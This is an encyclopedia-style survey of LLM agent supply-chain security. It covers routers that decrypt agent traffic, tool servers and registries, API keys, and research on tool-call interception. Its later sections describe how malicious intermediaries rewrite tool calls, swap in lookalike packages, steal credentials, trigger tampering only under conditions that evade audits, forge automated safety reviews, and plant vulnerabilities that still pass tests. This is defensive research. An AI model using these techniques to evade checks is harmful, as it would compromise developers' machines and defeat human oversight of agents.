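# Security of the LLM Agent Supply Chain: Intermediaries, Keys and Tool-Call Interception

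## The parties between an agent, its model and its tools

The supply chain of an LLM agent is the set of outside services and software through which the agent reaches its model and its tools. A large language model (LLM) is a system, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, that takes in text and produces text. An agent is a program that lets such a model choose actions in a loop and carries them out, such as searching the web, sending mail, editing files or spending money. The model usually runs on a company's servers, and the agent runs on the user's machine or a rented one. Much of what connects the two belongs to parties other than the user and the model's maker.

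The term "supply chain" comes from older software security. In 2020 intruders planted code in an update to SolarWinds' network-management software, and customers installed the update. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) draws a parallel with agents, whose frameworks depend on dozens of packages from outside authors.

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the model, a memory of past actions and stored knowledge, the tools, and the environment in which the tools act. Some tools only collect information, for example by searching or reading a file, while others make changes, for example by writing a file, sending an email or running a command. A plain chatbot gives an attacker a single route, from the user's input to the model's output, and each tool or data source a developer adds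 opens another. Coding agents have many such routes because they search a project, edit its source code, run its tests and execute shell commands.

### One turn of a coding agent

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a coding agent's traffic with a job in which a developer asks the agent to fix a failing build and the model answers with a command that installs a package. The example below shows one turn of that job, with typical details of a JavaScript project filled in.

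The agent first assembles a request, a structured message that contains far more than the developer's four words. It begins with the system prompt, the standing instructions that the agent's maker wrote for the model. The conversation so far follows, including the developer's instruction, the log of the failed build, and the files the agent has already opened, one of which lists the project's dependencies. The request also contains the tool definitions, each of which gives a tool's name, a description in ordinary language, and a schema that specifies the arguments the tool accepts. One of these tools, `run`, executes a shell command. An API, or application programming interface, is the address and message format through which one program uses another. Model APIs typically keep no memory between requests, so the agent resends the whole history on every turn. If a password enters the conversation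 once, for instance from a configuration file, it is sent along the route again with each later request.

The model's reply has two parts. One is text for the developer, to the effect that the build fails because the package lodash is missing and that the agent should install it. The other is a tool call, the structured part of the reply, which names the tool `run` and gives it the argument `npm install lodash`. Lodash is a widely used library of JavaScript helper functions, and npm is both a command for installing packages and the public registry from which the command fetches them. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Response Path*, write such a reply as

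r = (x, c),

where x is the text that the developer reads and c is the field that the agent executes. Nothing forces the two to agree. The agent's next action depends on c, so if x described one command and c contained another, the agent would run the one in c.

The agent then parses the tool call, checks it against the schema and applies its own permission settings. It may ask the developer to approve the command or proceed without asking. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports, citing earlier work, that most users of coding agents choose the mode that approves actions automatically. The command then runs on the developer's machine with the same authority as the developer, as Xie and colleagues put it. The npm program contacts the registry, downloads lodash and any dependencies, and writes them into the project.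 A package can also include scripts that run during installation.

Finally, the agent captures the command's output, adds it to the history and sends the model a new request. The model's reply may contain a tool call for another build, and the loop continues until a reply contains no tool call.

### Model providers and routers

On the shortest route, the agent sends its request directly to the model provider, the company that runs the model and produces the reply. The provider may not have trained the model itself. When a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers produced by training), anyone with enough hardware can run it, and many companies sell access to the same model.

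A longer route goes through a router (also called a gateway, relay or proxy), a service that receives requests at one address and forwards them. As Xie and colleagues describe it, the agent sends a request in the provider's usual format, together with a key that the router's operator issued. The router checks that key, picks a provider account from its pool, attaches that account's provider key, forwards the request, streams the reply back and records the usage for billing. Operators add conveniences such as switching to another account when one fails. To use a router, the developer only changes an address and a key in the agent's settings.

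Routers differ in who runs them and why people use them. Some are open-source programs that a company installs for its own staff, to keep provider keys and spending limits in one place; LiteLLM and New API are the two best known. OpenRouter is a hosted marketplace, where one account gives access to hundreds of models. Small resellers offer well-known models, often below the official price. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, give three reasons for using relays: lower prices, convenient means of payment, and access to models that providers do not offer in the user's region. Price cannot be the whole explanation, since ten of the 20 relays they tested charged the official price or more. Fu and colleagues add that software teams want a fallback when a provider is down and one interface that hides the differences between providers. Most router operators may well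 be honest, but Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, found several routers inserting malicious code into replies.

A request can pass through several routers in a row. A company's own gateway may forward it to a marketplace, which forwards it to a host, and a reseller may buy from another reseller. Wu and colleagues point out that when a reply is faulty, the user can see the fault without learning which intermediary caused it. The Japanese technology editor 一色 explains in *OpenRouterの利用量が1年で20倍超 今も加速する「AI共通API」について私たちが知るべきこと* that OpenRouter by default picks the host by criteria such as price and availability. Two successive calls to the same model can therefore reach different companies, including some the user never considered, unless the user specifies the host in advance.

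Agent software makes the longer route easy to take. Among the 60 most-used applications on OpenRouter, Luo and colleagues found 25 interactive agents or front ends to which a custom address could apply, and 23 of these accepted the user's own key or a custom address. The sample is biased toward a high figure because every application in it already worked with a router. The figure also counts applications that offer the setting, not users who change it.

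### Where the encryption ends

Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol that protects most internet traffic, including web pages whose addresses begin with "https". It protects each connection separately, letting a program check that it has reached the intended server and encrypting what the two exchange so that nobody between them can read it or alter it unnoticed.

When the agent connects directly to the model provider, the request to fix the build stays encrypted from the developer's machine to the provider's servers. A router splits this route into two connections. It terminates the agent's TLS connection, meaning that the connection ends at the router and the router decrypts the request. It then reads which model the agent wants and opens a second TLS connection to the provider. The router therefore holds the entire message in memory as plain text, including the system prompt,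 the project's files, the build log, the tool definitions, and any password that ended up in the conversation. The reply returns through the same two connections, so the router also has the instruction to install lodash in plain text before the agent receives it.

To get between two parties on a network, an attacker has to defeat the TLS encryption, forge a certificate or divert the traffic. Luo and colleagues stress that a router's operator needs none of that, because the user put the router there and gave it the right to decrypt. The connections on both sides of the router are sound, and every certificate check succeeds. But Xie and colleagues note that the agent cannot establish whether the reply it receives is exactly the one the provider sent.

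Wu and colleagues count some differences as normal service rather than abuse. A router may convert a message from one provider's format to another's, answer from a stored copy of an earlier reply, or fall back to a second model under an arrangement the user accepted. A rule that messages must pass through untouched would forbid much of what routers are for.

### Tool servers, skills and registries

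The agent also has suppliers for its tools. Some tools come with the agent, like the `run` command in the example. Others come from a tool server, a program that offers tools to any agent that connects to it. Most tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. Under MCP, the agent asks the server for a list of its tools, receives their names, descriptions and schemas, and passes these to the model with its next request. When the model calls one of the tools, the agent sends the arguments to the server, which runs the tool and returns the result. The server may be a small program on the developer's own machine or a service on the internet. The developer with the failing build might use one to fetch logs from the system that builds and tests each code change. MCP is useful because somebody can write the connection to a calendar, a database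 or a code host once, and every agent that supports MCP can use it.

A skill is a package of instructions and scripts that an agent loads to learn a task. For example, a skill for repairing builds could contain a page of advice for the model and a script that deletes stale files. People share skills through registries, as programmers share code through npm or the Python Package Index (PyPI). A registry stores successive versions of named packages and serves them on request. Nearly anyone can publish on the large public registries. A router handles messages while the agent is working, whereas a package or skill arrives once and stays on the machine. The two kinds of supplier can overlap, as with LiteLLM, a router that is itself a package on PyPI.

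Much of what comes in on this side ends up in the text that the model reads, which makes prompt injection possible. A model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text with no firm boundary between them, so an attacker can insert a sentence that leads the model to choose an action the user did not want. Kim and colleagues distinguish direct injection, where the attacker adds to the input that a user gives the agent, from indirect injection, where the attacker plants instructions in a web page or document and waits for an agent to retrieve it. A comment in one of the project's files, worded as an order to the model, would be indirect injection. Fu and colleagues distinguish prompt injection, which changes what the model decides, from tampering by a router, which can change a correct answer after the model has produced it.

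### Keys, tokens and identity providers

An API key is a long random string that a provider issues to a customer. The agent includes it in every request, and the provider charges the account the key belongs to. It is a bearer credential, so anyone who holds it can use it without further proof of identity. A developer who uses a router often has one key for the router, while the router's operator holds the keys for the providers behind it.

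An access token does a similar job but usually with tighter limits. It typically comes from an identity provider, a service such as Okta or Microsoft Entra that verifies a person's identity and confirms it to other programs. Suppose the coding agent needs to publish its repair on the team's code host. The developer signs in on a web page, sees a list of the permissions the agent requests, and approves it. The agent, or the tool server acting for it, then receives a token that covers those permissions, which are called its scope. The token commonly expires after a while, whereas an API key tends to stay valid until somebody cancels it. Many access tokens are also bearer credentials, so a thief can use a copy until it expires.

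"Token" also has an unrelated meaning in this field. Models process text in fragments of about a word, called tokens, and providers measure and bill usage by the number of tokens.

### How many people use routers

LiteLLM had 63,200 stars, which are roughly bookmarks, on the code-hosting site GitHub on November 12, 2026, according to Star History's *BerriAI/litellm*. Pepy.tech's *litellm* showed about 97 million downloads from PyPI in the 30 days to mid-November and 3.53 billion in all. These totals include installs by automated systems that reinstall the package each time they test software, so far fewer people or companies are behind them. New API had 51,700 stars and 12,600 forks (copies that other developers make, often to modify the code) on November 10, according to Star History's *QuantumNous/new-api*.

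OpenRouter measures its traffic directly. On August 19, 2026, when it announced its sale to the payments company Stripe, OpenRouter (2026) reported more than 10 trillion tokens a day from over 400 models, and a community of more than 10 million developers and companies. Global Times, in *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, reported 172 trillion tokens for the week of October 5 to 11, or nearly 25 trillion a day. These data cover only OpenRouter's traffic, although the newspaper presented them as worldwide use of AI. In *The Current State of AI Tokenomics*, Walker, OpenRouter's head of insights, put its weekly traffic in January 2025 at about half a trillion tokens.

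Free models account for only some of that growth. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) counted only paid tokens when it compared the weeks of January 5 and November 16, 2026. Token counts also rise faster than the number of users when agents replace chat, because an agent resends its history on every turn. According to Walker, agents passed people as the main source of tokens on OpenRouter on February 6, 2026.

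## Reading, changing and acting in the user's name: the threat model

A threat model sets out which parties could do harm and how. An agent's suppliers could do harm in three ways: by reading messages, changing them, or acting in the user's name.

A party can read a message if it holds the content as plain text at any point between sender and receiver. The length, timing and destination of a message do not count as content, though they can reveal information.

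A party can change a message if it can make the receiver accept something other than what the sender sent. Corrupting a few bits of a TLS connection does not qualify, because the receiving program detects the damage and drops the connection. Blocking a message does not qualify either, because the agent detects the failure.

A party can act in the user's name if it can use the user's authority, on the user's machine or at another service. It can do this directly, with a key or token, or indirectly, by steering the agent, which already has that authority. Security researchers call the indirect route a confused-deputy failure. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, trace it to agents that hold broad permissions and long-lived credentials, so an attacker who has no permissions can get the agent to use the ones it holds.

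All three definitions concern what an intermediary can do, so an honest router operator has the same powers as a thief in the same position. Reading can also let an intermediary act in the user's name. A router that finds a password in a build log can sign in as the developer a week later without having altered any messages, and the developer would see nothing wrong. Wu and colleagues point out that a relay can store conversations while returning correct answers, so testing its answers cannot reveal the copying.

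The table applies the three powers to the job of repairing a build by installing lodash.

| Party | Can read | Can change | Can act in the user's name | What it could do in the build job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of the agent software | Everything the agent handles | Everything the agent handles | Yes, directly | Run any command the developer could run |
| Network operator, such as an internet provider | No content, only sizes, times and addresses | Nothing without detection | No | See that the agent is in use, or cut it off |
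| Router, at any place in a chain | All requests and replies | All requests and replies | Yes, through rewritten tool calls or keys found in the traffic | Replace lodash with another package, or copy a password from a project file |
| Model provider | All requests | It writes the replies | Yes, through the tool calls it sends | Name a harmful package in the first place |
| Remote tool server | Calls to its own tools | Its tool descriptions and results | Yes, with any token it holds, or by misleading the model | Return a false build log that blames the wrong package |
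| Tool server or skill script on the developer's machine | Usually any file the developer can open | The same files | Yes, directly | Copy the source code, or delete more than stale files |
| Author of a package | The developer's files, once the package's code runs | The package | Yes, once its code runs | Publish a version of lodash that collects keys |
| Package registry | Which packages the machine requests | The packages it serves, unless the project has recorded checksums | Yes, through the code it serves | Serve an altered copy of lodash |
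| Identity provider | Sign-ins and granted permissions | Its statements about who somebody is | Yes, by issuing tokens | Sign in to the team's code host as the developer |
| Author of a web page or file that the agent reads | Nothing directly | Only that text | Only if the model obeys the text | Plant a comment that recommends a different package |

A remote tool server sees much less than a router. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026), a close reading of the study by Liu and colleagues, notes that such a server can forge its tools' output, while a router sees every tool call and the whole request around it. An attack through a harmful tool also depends on three conditions, according to *MalTool* (2026): users install the tool, the agent selects it for the task, and its code contains the harmful behaviour. A router needs only the user's original decision to send traffic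 through it.

### From permission to read to power to command

The case against ordinary routers is an argument in four steps.

1. The user lets a router read messages so that it can forward them.
2. Nothing technical separates reading a message from rewriting it.
3. The agent executes any well-formed tool call that it receives.
4. Permission to read therefore becomes power to command.

Luo and colleagues give a formal version, in which c is again the part of the reply r = (x, c) that the agent executes. Let exec(c) stand for carrying out c, and let auth_S(c) = 1 mean that model S produced c. The user wants the agent to follow the rule

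exec(c) only if auth_S(c) = 1.

On a direct connection the rule holds although the agent never checks it. The TLS connection ends at the provider's servers, so a field that arrives intact must have come from there. With a router in between, the agent still computes exec(c), but nothing establishes auth_S(c) any longer, and any c′ that fits the tool's schema runs just as the real c would have. Luo and colleagues call this the response-path integrity gap. In their terms an attack succeeds when

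exec(c′) ≠ exec(c) and view(r′) ≈ view(r),

where view is everything that the developer can inspect afterwards. In the build job, c′ might install a package with a name close to lodash while the text x still speaks of lodash.

A router needs the model's name and the customer's key to forward a request, and a token count to bill for it, but it does not need the project's files. Luo and colleagues built a system that encrypts the body of each message and leaves only the routing fields readable. Xie and colleagues built a router that hides the body from its operator, who still learns the length and timing of messages, the account and the token count. Routers read everything today because their designers built them that way. However, a user who wants services such as converting between providers' formats or choosing a model based on how hard the question is has to let some program read the prompt.

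A router's ability to rewrite the messages it reads also depends on current practice. In TLS, the party at the end of a connection holds the keys both for decrypting messages and for composing valid new ones. A digital signature separates these abilities, since anyone can read a signed message but nobody without the signing key can alter it undetected. E-mail uses such signatures in DKIM, a standard under which the sender's mail server signs a message before it passes through other servers. Liu and colleagues, whose full text Crosley quotes, knew of no major provider that signed its tool calls and found no such mechanism in the MCP specification. If providers signed their tool calls, a router could still read them but could not forge or alter them undetected.

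Whether the agent executes whatever arrives depends on its settings. Liu and colleagues tested OpenClaw, OpenCode, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and none of the four checked that a tool call was the one the model had sent. A permission prompt or a sandbox (an isolated environment with limited access) can still stop a command. But the prompt shows only c′, not c, and a developer who expects an install command will probably approve one. Many developers have also turned the prompts off. In 401 of 440 Codex sessions that passed through Liu and colleagues' decoy relays, the agent approved its own tool calls. A router can also call only the tools that the agent has, so it can do much less through an agent that can only search and read than through one that can run shell commands.

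An ordinary router today can issue any command that the user's agent would run without an effective check. For a coding agent, this includes file edits and changes to the project's dependencies. Fu and colleagues observe that a router can therefore alter the code as well as the text a developer reads.

Luo and colleagues add that the gap exists even when the router behaves perfectly, and they correctly conclude that closing it takes a new protocol rather than stricter vetting of routers. Vetting still lowers the chance that someone exploits the gap, and a company with a contract and a reputation to lose is a smaller risk than an anonymous reseller with the same technical capabilities.

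### Network attackers and prompt injection

Protocol designers often test their work against the Dolev–Yao attacker, an imagined attacker who can read, replace or withhold every message on the network. Luo and colleagues observe that a router has these powers from the start, whereas TLS keeps most of them from an attacker on a café's wireless network.

The usual remedies against network attackers therefore fail against routers. Certificate pinning makes a program accept only certificates specified in advance, and mutual TLS requires both ends of a connection to prove their identity. These measures confirm that the agent has reached the router the user chose, but they don't establish, as Liu and colleagues put it, whether the returned tool call is faithful to the provider's.

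Prompt injection, unlike a router that rewrites tool calls, has to persuade the model. Yang and colleagues call an attacker who uses it without tampering with the connection a "man-in-the-environment". The model may ignore the planted text, and providers can train it to do so, but this training doesn't stop a router from rewriting the finished tool call. Luo and colleagues measured both kinds of attack and found rewriting more successful, but they warn against comparing the results directly because only injection has to get past the model.

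The formal rule distinguishes injecting instructions into the model's input from rewriting its reply. After a successful injection, the model itself produced the harmful command c, so auth_S(c) = 1 and even a perfect proof of origin would let c through. The same proof would stop a rewritten command, for which auth_S(c) = 0. A router can carry out either attack because it handles both requests and replies. To inject, it adds an instruction to the request and then delivers the model's reply unchanged.

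### Employers, local proxies and cloud platforms

A gateway that a company runs for its staff can read and change every message and usually holds the provider keys, so it has the same powers as the anonymous reseller. But an intermediary is a third party, and the employer is arguably the user here, since it owns the code, pays for the model and often administers the laptop. The gateway therefore adds little to what the employer could already do. The gateway software's developers are still third parties, as is anyone who breaks into it. The employer is also a third party when an employee sends private matters through the gateway.

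A proxy on the user's own machine, such as the Agent Router described by the Agentic AI Foundation, splits the encrypted connection as a remote router does. If the proxy is not malicious, no additional company sees the messages at that point, because the proxy runs on the same machine as the agent. Luo and colleagues put part of their defence in a proxy of this kind. The risk depends on who controls the code at the point where the encryption ends.

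Researchers disagree about how to classify cloud platforms that resell models. Liu and colleagues count Amazon Bedrock and Azure OpenAI Service as routers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) excludes such documented sales channels from its study of "shadow APIs", services that sell indirect access to closed models in regions where the provider does not allow it and that do not disclose where requests go. A platform that runs the model on its own machines is a model provider, and one that only forwards requests is a router. Zhang and colleagues sort services by other criteria, such as whether a registered company is behind the service, whose key it uses, and whether it publishes terms. These criteria do not show what a service could do to a message, but they do indicate whom the user could hold responsible.

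### Compressed prompts and swapped models

Some gateways advertise changing messages as a feature. In LiteLLM, an operator can have the gateway shorten the prompt before the model receives it, and shorten it further for a small model that only decides how capable a model the task requires. Suppose the prompt sent to the model doing the task omits the line of the build log that gives the required version of lodash. The model then recommends the wrong version, and the agent executes its tool call. Response integrity, the property that the agent executes what the model produced, is intact, but the model did not receive the prompt the agent sent. The user needs integrity in both directions, so the system that Luo and colleagues propose signs requests as well as replies.

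A gateway may also truncate silently, dropping part of the conversation because of a hidden limit of its own. Lin, Wan and colleagues tested ten commercial gateways in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026). Their 25-turn conversation gave the model an identity and a user's preference, changed the preference midway, and asked for both at the end. In five runs through the official API, GPT-4o passed every check. Through one gateway, it passed only one of five checks at turn 24 and two of five at turn 25. Either truncation or a weaker model served under the same name would explain this.

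Some routers also make it hard to say which model produced a reply. *Micro-Agent* (2026), from the project behind the widely used model-serving program vLLM, describes routers that try a cheaper model first and move to a stronger one when a confidence score is too low, or that collect answers from a panel of models and have a judge and a final model turn them into one reply. The tool call c then doesn't come from a single model S. Users accept the router as the author of the tool call if they knowingly buy this service, but not if they asked for one particular model.

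Resellers can exploit the same uncertainty by quietly serving a cheaper model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) distinguishes substitution, where another model answers every request in a stream, from dilution, where it answers only a fraction, and notes that either may result from misconfiguration or cost control as well as deceit. Zhang and colleagues use the term "model provenance integrity" for the requirement that a service sold under a model's name run that model.

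The researchers tested this with fingerprinting, which sends a model chosen questions and compares its answers with those of known models. They examined eight models at each of three shadow APIs, and 11 of the 24 combinations failed. Requests for GPT-5 at two of the services gave answers closest to those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. On test services whose true models the researchers knew, the method was correct 96% of the time and wrongly flagged an honest service 3% of the time, so chance alone does not explain 11 failures. Not all of the failures look like attempts to save money, however, because at one service the answers to requests for GPT-5-mini matched those of the larger GPT-5.

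Lower accuracy doesn't reliably show that a service has swapped the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint test at all three services, yet it scored about 37% on medical exam questions through them and 84% through Google's own API. Altered instructions or settings could account for such a gap. Lin and colleagues classified individual replies, and their classifier recognised GPT-5 in 97% of those from the official API. Of the nine gateways that offered GPT-5, four had a rate of at least 92%, and the worst had a rate of 13%.

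Wu and colleagues report the most recent figures, for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. They asked 20 relays questions that the real models answer and cheaper ones tend to miss. Seven of the ten cheap relays gave answers that differed from the official model's, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. With so few services, the difference could be chance (p = 0.07). In a second round 11 to 18 days later, six of those nine relays still gave differing answers. One full-price relay passed the first round but failed the second, when some of its answers treated the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature as not yet awarded, as an older model would.

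Wu and colleagues do not claim to have identified any replacement. Three relays reported about 4,400 input tokens for a question that the official API counted as 36. This fits a long hidden instruction added to the request, which can by itself lower a model's scores. The test can also miss dilution. In simulations that replaced a quarter of Astra's answers with those of the cheaper GPT-6 Luna, it raised an alarm only 4% of the time.

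A swapped model is also a security issue for the agent's owner. A developer who lets an agent approve its own commands usually trusts it because of experience with a particular model. A weaker substitute may choose the wrong package even without an attacker.

### Chains of routers

Liu and colleagues give the example of a developer who buys access from a reseller on the Chinese marketplace Taobao. The reseller uses keys from a larger aggregator, which sends the request through OpenRouter to the company that runs the model. All four see the plain text, although the developer has configured only the first. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* stresses that one compromised router can alter a tool call without the others detecting it, because they have no original to compare it with. Replacing the reseller does not help if the new one buys from the same aggregator.

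If each of n routers is malicious with probability p, independently of the rest, the chance that a chain contains at least one malicious router is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Liu and colleagues caught 9 of 428 routers (2.1%) inserting malicious code. Using 2.1% as an illustrative value of p, the risk is 2.1% with one router and 1 − 0.979^4, or about 8.1%, with four. With p = 10%, the risk with four routers is 34%. For small p, the risk with n routers is about n times p, so each further router adds about as much risk as the first.

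Routers are not separate draws from one population, as the formula assumes. A marketplace with a public name and a reseller known only by a chat handle do not share the same p, and a reseller that looks for the cheapest supply probably picks riskier partners than it would at random. Many routers also share software. Zhang and colleagues found that 11 of 17 shadow APIs ran on open-source systems, mainly One API and its offshoot New API, so a single flaw could compromise most of them at once. The three services they tested on medical questions also agreed with Google's own Gemini 2.5 Flash at nearly the same rate, between 49.57% and 49.65%. The researchers could not establish why, but a common supplier is an obvious possibility.

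Such links make a chain less likely to contain at least one bad router than if the routers were independent with the same p, but more likely to contain several. However the risks are linked, the chance of at least one bad router is no lower than the risk of the riskiest router and no higher than the sum of all the routers' risks. For four routers at 2.1%, that means between 2.1% and 8.4%, so the figure for independent routers is near the top of the range. The value of p is the weaker part of the estimate because it comes from resold and free routers, counts only those that misbehaved while the researchers were watching, and leaves out routers that merely copy what they read.

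### If the provider is not honest

Nearly all of this work assumes that the model provider is honest. Xie and colleagues state this assumption and also exclude cases where the model produces a harmful tool call on its own. Luo and colleagues exclude malicious providers and malicious agent software. The assumption is reasonable because somebody has to write the tool call, and a user who doesn't trust the provider to do so has no use for the model. It also separates the risk that routers add from the risk the user has already accepted.

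Without the assumption, response integrity no longer protects the user. If a dishonest provider names a harmful package, it has produced c itself, so auth_S(c) = 1 and a signature on c would be valid. The same holds if intruders control the provider's servers, if planted text has misled the model, or if the model makes a bad choice on its own. Proof of origin doesn't help in these cases, but limits on the agent do if they apply regardless of who wrote the tool call. Examples are narrowly scoped keys, a sandbox, or a human who reads the command before approving it.

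How strong the assumption is also depends on the model. For a closed model bought directly from its maker, it covers a single well-known company, but for an open-weight model bought through a marketplace, it covers every host the marketplace might pick, including companies the user could not name.

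## Tool calls changed on their way back from the model

Tool-call interception is an attack in which an intermediary reads or replaces the structured part of a model's reply before the agent executes it. A router that rewrites replies can choose what to change and when, and some choices make the attack much harder to notice than others.

### Payload injection, secret exfiltration and two ways to hide

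Liu and colleagues divide a malicious router's attacks into two types, payload injection and secret exfiltration, and describe two variants of payload injection that are harder to detect.

In payload injection, the router rewrites a tool call after the provider sends it. It keeps the tool's name and the format of the arguments, so the altered call passes the agent's schema check. In an example from the paper, cited by Crosley, a shell command fetches an installer and the router changes only the installer's address, so a developer who expects an installation still sees one.

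In secret exfiltration, the router leaves requests and replies unchanged. It searches them for strings that look like credentials, for example in environment variables (settings that programs pass to one another, often including passwords), and keeps what it finds.

Dependency-targeted injection is payload injection aimed at commands that install packages. The attacker first registers a package on the public registry under a name that a hurried reader would mistake for a well-known one, and the router then substitutes that name in the command. Checking which domains the command contacts doesn't catch this, because the command still contacts the genuine registry. The damage can outlast the session because the package stays in the machine's cache, where later sessions can pick it up.

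In conditional delivery, the router alters tool calls only when some condition holds and otherwise forwards everything unchanged. The conditions Liu and colleagues list depend on which tool the model calls, words in the conversation, signs of who the user is or how the agent is set up, the time, and the number of requests so far.

All four attacks succeeded when Xie and colleagues ran them against an ordinary router. Liu and colleagues built a research proxy that carries out the attacks and sent 1,000 tool-calling requests per attack through each of the four agents they examined. The agent received a usable rewritten call in 100% of cases for plain payload injection and 99.6% for swapped dependencies. These figures measure only delivery, so a permission prompt or a sandbox might still have stopped some of the commands.

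### Why a clean test proves little

Suppose an auditor opens an account with a router, sends n requests and inspects every tool call that comes back. If the router tampers with each request at random with probability q, the chance that the auditor sees nothing wrong is

(1 − q)^n.

If one request in 500 is tampered with (q = 0.002), a test of 100 requests misses the tampering 82% of the time. The auditor needs about 1,500 requests for a 95% chance of catching it, which is tedious but affordable.

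This calculation assumes that a router tampers at random. With conditional delivery, an auditor can detect tampering only if one of their requests meets the condition, and for many conditions none ever will. In the market survey by Liu and colleagues, one router behaved properly for the first 50 requests, so it would have passed any ten-request test. Another tampered only when the agent approved its own commands and the project was in one of two programming languages. An auditor who approves commands manually, or who tests with a project in a third language, would not detect that tampering no matter how many requests they sent.

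An auditor cannot test every condition under which a router might change a tool call, because the operator can combine conditions freely and the auditor doesn't know which ones are in use. Xie and colleagues conclude that an auditor with a finite set of probes sees only benign behaviour. Liu and colleagues likewise say that the routers in which their survey found nothing may have had conditions that their requests never met.

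A single altered tool call is enough to show that a router tampers with calls, but a test that finds none is evidence only about requests like the ones the auditor sent. Auditors can improve their chances of catching tampering by making the test resemble real work, with the same agent, projects and permission settings, and an account several months old. They also need to know what the provider actually sent. A model rarely answers the same request twice in the same words, so a reply that differs from an earlier one doesn't prove tampering by itself.

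Comparing many replies statistically partly solves this problem. Luo and colleagues applied Model Equality Testing, which estimates whether two sets of replies come from the same model. In their attack, the router rewrites the tool call and then has the same model reword the surrounding text to match the style. The test flagged 54.2% of these runs, compared with 90.0% of the runs in which the router had tampered with the request instead. Their claim that such audits find no anomalies after rewording is stronger than their results support, since a test set to a 5% error rate would flag far fewer runs by chance. Even so, the test misses almost half of the tampered runs, so passing it does not show that a router leaves tool calls unchanged.

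### An experiment with four coding agents

Fu and colleagues tested whether agents execute the altered calls, which the delivery figures don't show. They built SIDEL, a test framework that places a router they control between an agent and its provider, and ran Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode through it. Each agent worked in an isolated container on three randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects, with the projects' code and tests.

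For each task, the researchers first recorded an ordinary run, including every reply from the provider. In later runs the router replayed those replies, except on one randomly chosen turn, when it delivered an altered reply. Because the other replies were fixed, the researchers could attribute differences in the agent's behavior to the alteration.

The researchers wrote 400 malicious tool calls by hand, 100 each for running malicious code, writing buggy code, stealing private data and attacking the project's supply chain. Of these, 277 were shell commands, 74 created a file and 49 edited an existing one. Each call ran once on every task, for 1,200 runs per configuration.

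The router delivered the calls in four ways, from crude to subtle. With r = (x, c) for the provider's reply, as before, and a for the attacker's call, they were:

- substitution, in which the router discards the reply and sends (∅, a), a tool call with no text;
- appending, in which it sends (x, c ‖ a), so that everything the model intended still happens and one more action follows it;
- polished injection, in which it sends (x′, c′), where c′ contains a and the text x′ has new wording that accounts for it;
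- distribution alignment, in which it generates a new reply token by token, blending the model's probabilities for an honest reply with those for a reply that includes a.

Substitution leaves a tool call with no explanation, and appending leaves one that the text never mentions. The two subtler methods keep the text consistent with the call. Distribution alignment is limited in practice because a router needs the model's probabilities for each next token. A company that hosts an open-weight model has these probabilities, but a reseller of a closed model generally does not.

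None of the four agents blocked an injected call in any of the 19,200 runs, 1,200 for each combination of agent and the four methods. Each agent ran in its most permissive mode, in which it executes commands without asking.

Fu and colleagues then tried the agents' more cautious built-in modes: Claude Code's planning mode, automatic mode and the mode that accepts file edits automatically, Codex's Auto mode, Cursor's Auto-review, and OpenCode's planning mode. These blocked nothing either.

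Claude Code's planning mode is supposed to be read-only, but it works only by instructing the model, in the prompt, to change nothing. The part of the program that executes tool calls does not enforce this restriction. An injected call does not come from the model, so it can make changes even when the model follows the instruction.

The modes with automated review fail for another reason. Before running a command, the agent asks a model whether the command is safe, and both the question and the answer pass through the same router as the tool call. Anyone who can rewrite the tool call there can also change the answer to say that the command is safe.

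The zeros cover only modes that run without a person. The researchers left out Claude Code's default mode, in which a person approves actions, because they wanted to measure automatic behaviour, so the result does not show how often an attentive developer would refuse. They also do not separately explain the results for Claude Code's edit-accepting mode or OpenCode's planning mode, so it is less clear what a developer should conclude about those two.

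The researchers also ran Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Kimi-2.7 Code and Qwen3.6-Plus, using substitution to inject the calls, and again no run blocked one. The agent's task success rate fell by 0.91 percentage points with the two DeepSeek models and by about 7.3 points with the other two, and runs became 0.30 to 2.13 turns longer. These effects are small enough that developers who judge a session by whether it fixed the bug would have little reason to look further.

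In one run, the agent was investigating a false warning in SQLFluff, a tool that checks database code for style errors. It had made a plan and was reading the relevant rule and its tests when, on the fourth turn, an injected command downloaded a script from the internet and ran it. The command had nothing to do with the bug, but it triggered no review.

The study is small, with three tasks, one run for each pairing of task and malicious call, and one injected call per run. The finding of zero built-in protection probably doesn't depend on the tasks, because the agents don't compare the call they receive with the one the provider sent. The changes in task success do depend on the tasks, and Fu and colleagues warn that their numbers would differ in other settings.

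Using recorded replies leaves a larger gap. In a live session, the agent resends the conversation on the next turn, so the model receives a history containing a command it never issued, along with the output. A capable model might remark on that, but in the replayed runs the next reply was already fixed. A router also handles requests, so it could delete the evidence from the history before forwarding it. The experiment did not test whether a model would notice the command or whether a router could hide it.

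### Insecure code that passes its tests

Luo and colleagues looked for tampering that, unlike a downloaded script, leaves no suspicious line in the log. In their main attack, the router changes one field of a benign edit from the model so that the code still works but contains a vulnerability. The tests pass and the agent reports success even though the change is insecure, an outcome they call False-Green Verification. They ran the attack on New API, the open-source router, with two open-weight models (MiniMax-M2.5 and GLM-5.1) and three closed ones (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4).

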